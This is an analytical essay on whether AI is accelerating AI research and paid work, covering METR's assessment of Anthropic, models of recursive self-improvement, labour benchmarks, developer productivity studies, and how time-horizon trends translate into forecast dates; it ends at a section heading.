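Suppose AI makes 80% of the research labour behind a new model ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. If every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, 100 days of labour shrink to 20 + 80/10 = 28 days, so labour becomes about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor of s,

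speed-up = 1/((1 − a) + a/s)

Even if the 80% took no time at all, the speed-up would only be 5, because the other 20 days would remain.

Waiting for experiments can reduce the speedup further. If the same project also spends 100 days waiting for experiments to run, and AI doesn't shorten that wait, the total falls from 200 days to 128, which makes the project only about 1.6 times as fast. AI could shorten the wait by designing smaller experiments, or lengthen it by producing more ideas that compete for the same chips.

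Ideas also get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. If the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last, a team that works twice as fast will take just as long to make it.

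Counts of output are therefore a poor guide to progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A commenter on a model of researcher uplift by METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that if non-coding work took half of people's time and strictly limited their output, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase suggests that engineers now write more code for each idea, perhaps because ideas have become so easy to try.

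### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt by outsiders to measure the speed-up inside an AI company. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

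The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

After also considering the interviews and other internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

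Unreleased models affected the result. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

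In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity isn't the same as company-wide progress. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

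The staff's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict METR's. By the formula above, speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold doubles the speed of the whole. But "12 times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, under which the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. It rates a gain of that size as very unlikely.

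### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress has doubled and the 80% refers to the increase in speed, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI. AI would then be making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2). The same calculation gives an AI factor of 1.2 if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.1 if it is 3 times as fast. These factors exclude any help that AI was already giving before October 2025.

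METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the most obvious alternative explanations, did not cause the acceleration. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026 and not to the whole year.

AI contributed mostly by helping people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous work mattered less, though METR saw signs that it would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

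Outsiders can't properly check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defends the decision. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which at least makes confirmation bias less likely.

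Anthropic's statements show how much can depend on what a company publishes. In August, its public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

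A factor of two matters because it is Anthropic's warning threshold. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

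### Rising inputs, larger models and catching up

Sceptics can accept that scores have grown faster and still doubt that AI caused it. AI companies have been rapidly adding staff, chips and data, which would bring progress even if no researcher used AI. Steady growth in these inputs alone would not explain an acceleration, but faster growth in one of them could. METR's finding on training compute doesn't cover the number of researchers, the chips available for experiments or spending on training data. METR saw internal data on staff numbers and other inputs, but readers mostly have to trust its judgement about how much these inputs mattered.

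The jump in early 2026 may also have come from Anthropic building a bigger model, an explanation Todd considers in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Claude Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Such a jump brings future gains forward, but a company can't keep repeating it at the same rate. Todd also suggests that models may have been learning general skills for working as agents, which would speed up progress on agentic benchmarks. He thought both explanations were possible and doubted that more productive researchers were the cause. The later, unreleased models make a single jump less likely, but they don't rule out his suggestion about general skills.

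A new method can also speed up a trend. Epoch AI found an acceleration that seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024, well before agents did a substantial share of AI research. So although Anthropic's models began to improve faster when its staff began to use AI more, the timing is only weak evidence that the AI use caused the faster improvement.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. If the best model in the industry gains 10 points a year, a company that starts 5 points behind and catches up in a year gains 15 points. That is 1.5 times the normal rate, even though the frontier has not accelerated. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier, because a company can copy methods that others have shown to work.

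METR's own figures are consistent with this explanation. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons METR gives for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make those companies' scores a poor basis for judging Anthropic's progress. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

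These explanations make it quite plausible that the true factor is near the lower end of METR's range. They don't make it likely that AI contributed nothing, because METR's interviews and internal data support the same conclusion as the scores, although outsiders are least able to examine that evidence.

### Using one proxy to validate another

METR found that AI progress sped up after time horizons grew rapidly, but this is little independent evidence that horizons predict self-improvement. METR measured the speed-up mainly with AECI, an index of benchmark scores, and such indices agree closely with time horizons, so the comparison is largely between one set of benchmarks and another.

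If developers mainly got better at training models on checkable tasks, horizons and AECI would both rise faster, even if the search for better training methods had not sped up. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. The figure of 1.9 also depends on the index's scale, which depends on the curve its designers chose.

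None of this makes the study circular as a measurement of benchmark progress. METR limited its claim to well-specified tasks, and for those the index is appropriate. The problem arises only when someone uses the result as independent evidence that benchmarks predict AI's ability to improve AI. To break the circle, researchers would need outcomes that don't come from the same kind of test:

- **Efficiency of training.** Researchers could measure how much computing power a company needs to train a model that predicts unseen text equally well. If AI is speeding up research, this should fall faster than before. METR saw data on such efficiency but could publish little of it.
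- **Randomised access.** A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare what they discover over several months. This would also show whether AI caused the difference. Teams share discoveries, so the company would have to keep them fairly separate.
- **Blind expert judgement.** Experts could rate a company's research results from different years without knowing when people produced them or how much AI they used.

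Randomised access would be the most convincing test but also the hardest for a company to run while racing its competitors. Data on training efficiency already exist, so publishing a coarse version would be much easier.

### When a speed-up sustains itself

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion require each improvement in AI to speed up the next, not just a single doubling in the rate of progress that then holds steady. Tadepalli models when such repeated acceleration could happen if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

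AI can contribute more to research by increasing its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, or its efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Tadepalli shows that both have to improve fast enough, because neither can replace the other.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity can't exceed

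L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, work has to come in fixed proportions. If α is 80%, the limit is then 5 times the human team's capacity, the same limit as in the earlier example. With Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, it is about 62 times. How much the remaining human tasks matter therefore depends heavily on σ, and estimates of how easily AI research can substitute computing power for labour range from not at all to quite easily.

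If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Suppose its chips can run enough AI to do the work of 100 researchers. An AI that can do 95% of research tasks instead of 50% still adds at most 100 researchers' worth of work.

### The role of the time horizon

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses time horizons to estimate how fast capability grows. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and that the share of work in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Every doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work.

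With the baseline of k = 1.31, each doubling would automate about 60% of the remaining work. If people still had to do half the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and a second would reduce it to 8%. With k = 0.52, the lowest value in Tadepalli's range, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining work.

The calculation uses these baseline values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
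|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth in efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) |
| g_R | Growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) |
| g_h | Growth in the 50% time horizon | 1.93 (doubling every 131 days) |
| s | Share of horizon growth due to better software | 0.46 |
| k | How quickly the remaining work thins out at longer lengths | 1.31 |
| σ | Substitution between tasks | 0.61 |

The model counts only horizon growth from better software, because it holds the number of chips fixed. An explosion then requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

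efficiency returns = g_ν/g_R

capability returns = k·s·g_h/((1 − σ)·g_R)

The efficiency ratio is 1.07, which means that each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. This is barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the process. The capability ratio is 3.45, well above 1.

The inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, only the capability condition held, in 7% only the efficiency condition held, and in another 7% neither did. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

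In the model, learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none. If the model is right, forecasters trying to predict whether AI progress will feed on itself would learn more from how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance than from METR's doubling time. Existing estimates of that rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

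Horizons may still matter. The model assumes that METR's horizons describe research work, and the estimate of k comes from 96 tasks in METR's suite. The suite has few very long tasks, and real research may contain much more long work. With the other inputs at their baselines, the capability condition fails if k is below about 0.38.

The choice of success rate may matter too, although Tadepalli argues that it doesn't because 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same rate in METR's original study. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, while the implied 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. The capability ratio, instead of 3.45, would be about 3 with the 50% horizon and about 0.8 with the 80% horizon. The 80% figures are fragile, but they show that the result could depend on how reliable AI has to be before researchers can leave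 a task to it.

Tadepalli also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. The model also omits exceptionally good research judgement, which could make an explosion more likely. It treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a more efficient worker on that task, whereas other forecasters expect such an AI to speed up progress greatly.

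Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the same feedback in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* and also distinguish capability from efficiency. Tadepalli explains that they focus on measuring directly how strongly one quantity responds to another, rather than deriving it from a model of separate tasks. Their approach needs fewer assumptions but can make less use of historical data. It would require companies to publish more about how their research responds to additional AI labour, chips and staff.

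METR's doubling doesn't show whether the process sustains itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were not fixed. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding changed several times during the study.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much of its research is automated. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) divides the company's model research into 378 task categories, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

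The index is closer to the target than a time horizon is, because it covers work the company needs. But Anthropic used its own models as raters, and a model may misjudge how much another version of itself can do. Anthropic has published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't rate the same tasks.

A share of 26% is also far too small to double the pace of research by itself. Even if AI did that part instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by the formula at the start. Any larger speed-up has to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

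The index allows a rough test of Tadepalli's conversion from horizons to automation. At the rate in the table, horizons double about 1.4 times in six months. If people led 99% of the work in February, the baseline model predicts that they would lead about 28% in August, but the index shows 74%. To match the index, k would have to be about 0.3, below the level at which the capability condition fails.

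Part of the difference may be delay, because the index measures what Claude leads in practice, the model concerns what AI could do, and staff need time to reorganise their work around a new ability. Two readings six months apart also can't show whether automation follows the curve Tadepalli assumes. A longer series with independent ratings would show whether each doubling of the horizon automates a steady fraction of the remaining research.

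## Evidence on paid work and economic output

In 2025, the best AI model had a time horizon of about an hour. Most emails take much less time than that to write, so Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* why people still wrote their own. Horizons have since grown to about a working week, which makes the question harder to dismiss.

### Why people still write their own emails

Epoch AI gives three explanations. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and AI may be much worse at other work. A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. Real tasks also depend on one another and on information the AI doesn't have.

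Chess illustrates the first explanation. On a similar chart for chess, computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, although they could do almost nothing else. Recent data also support this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The median project in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, takes 11.5 hours, so the model should complete about half of the projects if its horizon carried over, but The Decoder reports that it completed 4.17%.

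Some of this gap exists because the freelancers are specialists, while METR measures how long tasks take newcomers. But even if a newcomer needed ten times as long as a freelancer, METR's curve would predict a success rate of 12% to 21%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work.

Emails illustrate the problem of missing information. To answer an email about a possible job, an AI would need to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. Someone could easily give it a calendar, but not a record of every conversation at work.

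Access to information may not be enough for a model to do a task well, either. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) shortened the instructions for a set of professional tasks to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

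### How reliable an AI has to be

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus emphasizes the second explanation. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. METR's tasks seemed to have become too easy to measure Claude Mythos Preview, but he points out that this was true only at the 50% level. At 80% or 95%, the same tasks would still be hard enough to measure progress.

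Epoch AI suggests that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, and Kwa says some work needs 98%. If success rates follow the type of curve METR uses, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 98% horizon of only 3 to 27 minutes, depending on the curve's slope. These figures are too uncertain to rely on, but they show how a model could complete week-long tasks half the time and still not be a ten-minute AGI.

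The success rate that a user needs depends on the cost of checking the work and of missing a mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who has an AI attempt a task, reviews the result, and does the task again if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − p)·H

where M is the cost of the AI's attempt, R the cost of the review, p the AI's success rate and H the cost of doing the task without AI. In their data, H averaged $361 and R averaged $86, while an attempt by GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. Delegation therefore pays if the AI succeeds more than about 24% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, which reduced the expected cost to $307. GPT-4o succeeded only 12.5% of the time, so trying it first raised the cost to $402.

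This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches 90% of failures, and that each failure that gets through costs L. The expected cost becomes

M + R + (1 − p)·(0.9·H + 0.1·L)

The table uses this formula to find the success rate at which delegation breaks even, and compares it with using the AI's work without review. The error costs are invented.

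| Cost of an undetected error | Success rate needed with review | Success rate needed without review |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 27% | 28% |
| $5,000 | 67% | 93% |
| $50,000 | 95% | 99.3% |
| $150,000 | 98% | 99.8% |

Marcus's objection therefore holds only for work where mistakes are both serious and easy to miss. A programmer who can run a reliable test in a minute can benefit from an AI that usually fails, but a pharmacist who can check a dose only by recalculating it gains almost nothing from one that is right 90% of the time. People make undetected errors too, so L should include only the extra cost of the AI's errors.

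Serious errors can cancel out a modest saving. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave the wrong diagnosis. These failures occurred in nearly 2% of all tasks. If the reviewer missed all of them, an average cost above about $3,300 per error would wipe out GPT-5's average saving of $54 per task.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

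OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and the result is typically a document, spreadsheet or presentation. On a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

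Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round of tests. The experts rated its work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. The scores of OpenAI's models rose roughly linearly over time, and models did worse on longer tasks.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, got a very different result in the same month. They bought 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, along with the original instructions and files. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. On average, they took people 28.9 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

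The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which would have earned it $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic. About 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files or similar problems. One typical failure was an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

The two scores are compatible because the benchmarks include different work. GDPval tasks come with full instructions and mostly involve the kinds of files that language models handle well, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require an AI to inspect and correct a video or 3D model. A forecaster who saw only GDPval would have expected far more automation than one who saw only the Remote Labor Index.

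Scores on the freelance projects have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced new results in mid-2026, about eight months after the first. The Decoder reports scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The evaluators could judge only 218 of Fable 5's projects because the US government restricted access to the model, but counting all the others as failures would still give it 14.6%. Marcus had guessed that Claude Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%. Even Fable 5, a later model, scored under 20%.

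This growth is at least as fast as METR's trend would suggest. Going from 2.5% to 16.1% raises the log-odds of success by 2.0. On METR's tasks, each doubling of length lowers the log-odds by 0.4 to 0.6, so the same gain would offset three to five doublings. Horizons doubled about twice in those eight months. The comparison is rough because the first score represents only six successful projects, and success on freelance work may depend less on length, as Mertens and colleagues found for office tasks. Developers may also have fixed easy problems, such as corrupted files, first. Still, the result does not suggest that AI has stopped improving at paid work outside software while horizons grow.

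Even a perfect score on either benchmark would leave a lot of work untested. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over whole professions. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes projects that require teamwork or talking to the client.

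### Running a vending machine

Running a business also means dealing with the consequences of earlier decisions. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests this by having an AI run a simulated vending machine. Each step, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs.

Anthropic tried something similar with real customers in 2025. A Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money.

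*AutoVend* (2026) describes several extensions of the idea. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a whole year, and in a related version several agents compete, each with its own machine. Other benchmarks simulate online shops or a supermarket. According to the paper, it is hard to tell from the final balance why an agent did well or badly, so some researchers also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

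These tests are closer to producing wealth than coding tasks are, because they score how much money the agent accumulates. But running a vending machine for a year is not a year-long task in METR's sense, because most days' decisions are short and nearly independent. The test therefore mainly measures whether an agent stays consistent and avoids expensive mistakes. Simulated customers are also easier to exploit than real ones.

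### Do models with longer horizons do better at paid work?

Across model generations, models with longer time horizons mostly score higher on these benchmarks. OpenAI's models rank, from worst to best, GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 on GDPval, and Anthropic's rank Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index. A forecaster could have got almost the same rankings from the models' release dates alone.

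Comparing models of similar age is more informative, and in those comparisons time horizon predicts performance less well. GPT-5 had the longest horizon of any model when it came out in August 2025, but it scored lower on GDPval than Claude Opus 4.1, released the same month. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, while Claude's documents and slides looked better. Appearance matters to a paying client but hardly affects the result of an automatic test of code. Some of the difference was easy to remove, since a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points.

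The first Remote Labor Index results are too close to rank the models. Manus beat GPT-5 by two projects out of 240. Later results show meaningful differences, but the leading models were released in different months, so release date could explain the differences. Researchers would need to test more models of the same age on more projects to find out whether time horizons or ECI scores improve on predictions from release date alone.

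### Developers with and without AI

Benchmarks don't measure how much AI helps the person using it. Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI made experienced open-source developers faster. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time had horizons of about an hour, so a model could do well on METR's benchmark and still slow down developers who knew their code.

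METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was unclear how long the task had taken. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection bias worse.

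As a hypothetical example, if developers held back from a trial the 30% of their work on which AI would halve the time, and AI saved 4% of the time on the rest, the trial would show a 4% saving, but the saving across all their work would be about 18%. METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

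Company records avoid this problem because they include everyone, though they cannot show what would have happened without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit their use of AI tools.

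The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains, one of which was not statistically significant, but both methods probably underestimate an effect that grows with use.

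The gain probably didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target, because the typical pull request got larger and most of the gain came months after each developer started using AI. Longer working hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. However, none of these checks measures the value of the extra code.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and many of those reviews were approvals without comment. Developers didn't undo changes more often, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but that figure would not reflect slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

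Horizons grew much more than output over roughly the same period, from about 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or 3.6 doublings. If the growth in horizons caused all of the gain in output, each doubling multiplied developers' productivity by 1.1 to 1.2, close to the factor of 1.2 that someone who worked on METR's tasks had guessed. This estimate comes from a single company, where staff were also learning to use the tools, and the gain was much smaller in old code than in new. But it shows how horizons could keep doubling while the output of developers using the models grows fairly slowly.

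### More code than products

A pull request is still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also looked at software releases, and found that AI raised coding activity far more than releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports increases of up to 180% for coding activity and 30% for releases. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, add that the study also found more new applications in software marketplaces without a corresponding rise in total use.

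The drop from 180% to 30% is what one would expect if coding is only part of making a release. If coding used to take up 36% of the work, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while leaving everything else unchanged, releases become 1.3 times as frequent. The lack of extra users is a different problem, because faster coding doesn't give customers more time or more needs.

In an extreme case, an open-source project called the Craft suite produced 12 applications in 12 days of public development. The applications are meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel, and they contain more than 2.6 million lines of code. AI helped write at least 61% of the changes. In its own roadmaps, the project rates the typical application as 50% ready for real work.

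Malo and colleagues also looked for signs that companies were building software instead of buying it. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the software with AI. But purchased software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software built in-house fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. National accounts value in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so the figure would not change if the same developers built twice as much for the same pay.

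### What AI companies' revenue shows

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any measure of their customers' output. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief (Sherwood News, 2026). Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

Customers evidently value the product, since businesses rarely spend this much for long without expecting something in return. But their spending, and therefore Anthropic's revenue, is a poor guide to how much they gain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer, the company's own measure of output, rose by a factor of about 1.7.

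The company may still have made a good bargain. If a developer costs a hypothetical $15,000 a month, an extra 6% of useful work would pay for the AI. The revenue is consistent with a productivity gain of 6% or 100%, or with a loss that management hasn't noticed yet.

Revenue can also understate the wealth that AI produces. Competition and better technology lower prices, so customers may pay much less than the work is worth to them. The lowest cost of solving at least 60% of the tasks on one coding benchmark fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 by August 2025. A seller that passed on the whole reduction would need about 39 times as many sales to keep its revenue constant.

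Some AI revenue is money moved from other sellers rather than new wealth, as when a customer cancels another subscription to pay for an AI. An AI company also has to pay for chips and electricity, so its contribution to economic output is smaller than its sales. Past revenue growth may not continue. Marcus criticises an extrapolation that puts Anthropic's revenue at $2 trillion in 2030, and compares it to assuming that a baby will keep doubling in weight as fast as it did in its first months.

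### Missing capability or slow adoption

The gap between what models do on METR's tasks and what they add to the economy could have two explanations. AI may not yet be able to do most paid work, or it may be able to, but firms are slow to change how they operate. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that inventions such as electricity and computers often take years or decades to spread through the economy, because regulations, culture and procedures have to change.

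The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that AI still lacks capabilities needed for paid work. Its results don't depend on managers reorganising work or customers trusting the AI. The AI gets the instructions and files for each project, and even the best model tested still fails on more than 80% of the projects. A survey that Epoch AI cites also supports this, although it is from 2025. Of the people who never used AI at work, 58% said the tools were not helpful or not needed for their job, while only 14% said they didn't understand how to use them.

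Slow adoption also matters. At the company with the pull-request target, the gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing for months. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that clients now ask freelancers for new combinations of skills and offer larger budgets for AI-related projects. This suggests that companies are still working out what to use AI for, though OpenAI has an interest in the result.

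Better models and more experience usually come together over time, so the two explanations are hard to separate. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of three model releases and failed. When they added a fake August 2025 release as a check, its effect seemed as large as those of the real releases.

To test whether output grows mainly because models improve or because people learn to use them, a company could randomly assign some teams to keep one model for a year and give the others every new one. If output rose nearly as fast in the teams that kept the same model, the growth would mostly come from people learning to use what they already had. If their output levelled off while the other teams' kept rising, the model's abilities would have been the main limit.

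New businesses offer a second test, because they have no old procedures to change. If AI can already do most of the work in an industry, founders who organise a company around it should be able to undercut established firms with a fraction of the staff. If they hire nearly as many people per sale as established firms do, slow adoption by those firms is not the main problem.

Researchers could run a cheap, small-scale trial with email by giving an AI a volunteer's calendar, old messages and notes on recent conversations, then measuring what share of its replies the volunteer would send unchanged. A high share would mean that people write their own emails mainly because nobody has connected the AI to the information it needs, while a low share would mean that the ten-minute AGI doesn't exist yet.

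## Turning the trend into a date

To turn the growth of time horizons into a date, a forecaster needs the current horizon, the doubling time, and a threshold, which is the horizon at which they expect the target capability to appear. The waiting time is then

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Suppose the current horizon is 16 hours, the most that METR's older task suite could measure reliably, and the threshold is a month of work, or 167 hours. The threshold is 10.4 times the current horizon, or 3.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 12 months if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven months, the slow end of METR's long-run estimate.

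| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Months needed at 3.6 per doubling | Months needed at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 | 24 |
| Six months | 6.0 | 21 | 42 |
| One year | 7.0 | 25 | 49 |
| Three years | 8.6 | 31 | 60 |

The choice of threshold affects the projected date as much as the growth rate does. Slower growth delays reaching a one-month time horizon by 12 months, while raising the threshold from one month to three years adds 19 months even at the faster growth rate.

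The date also depends on the required success rate and the type of work. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 4 hours. Reaching a month would take 5.4 more doublings, or 19 months at the faster pace. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the implied 50% horizon was 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 and had been doubling every five months. At that rate it would reach a month in spring 2029. The implied 80% horizon on the same tasks was 16 minutes and growing so slowly that it would take about 14 years to reach a month, though those figures are fragile.

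### Choosing a threshold

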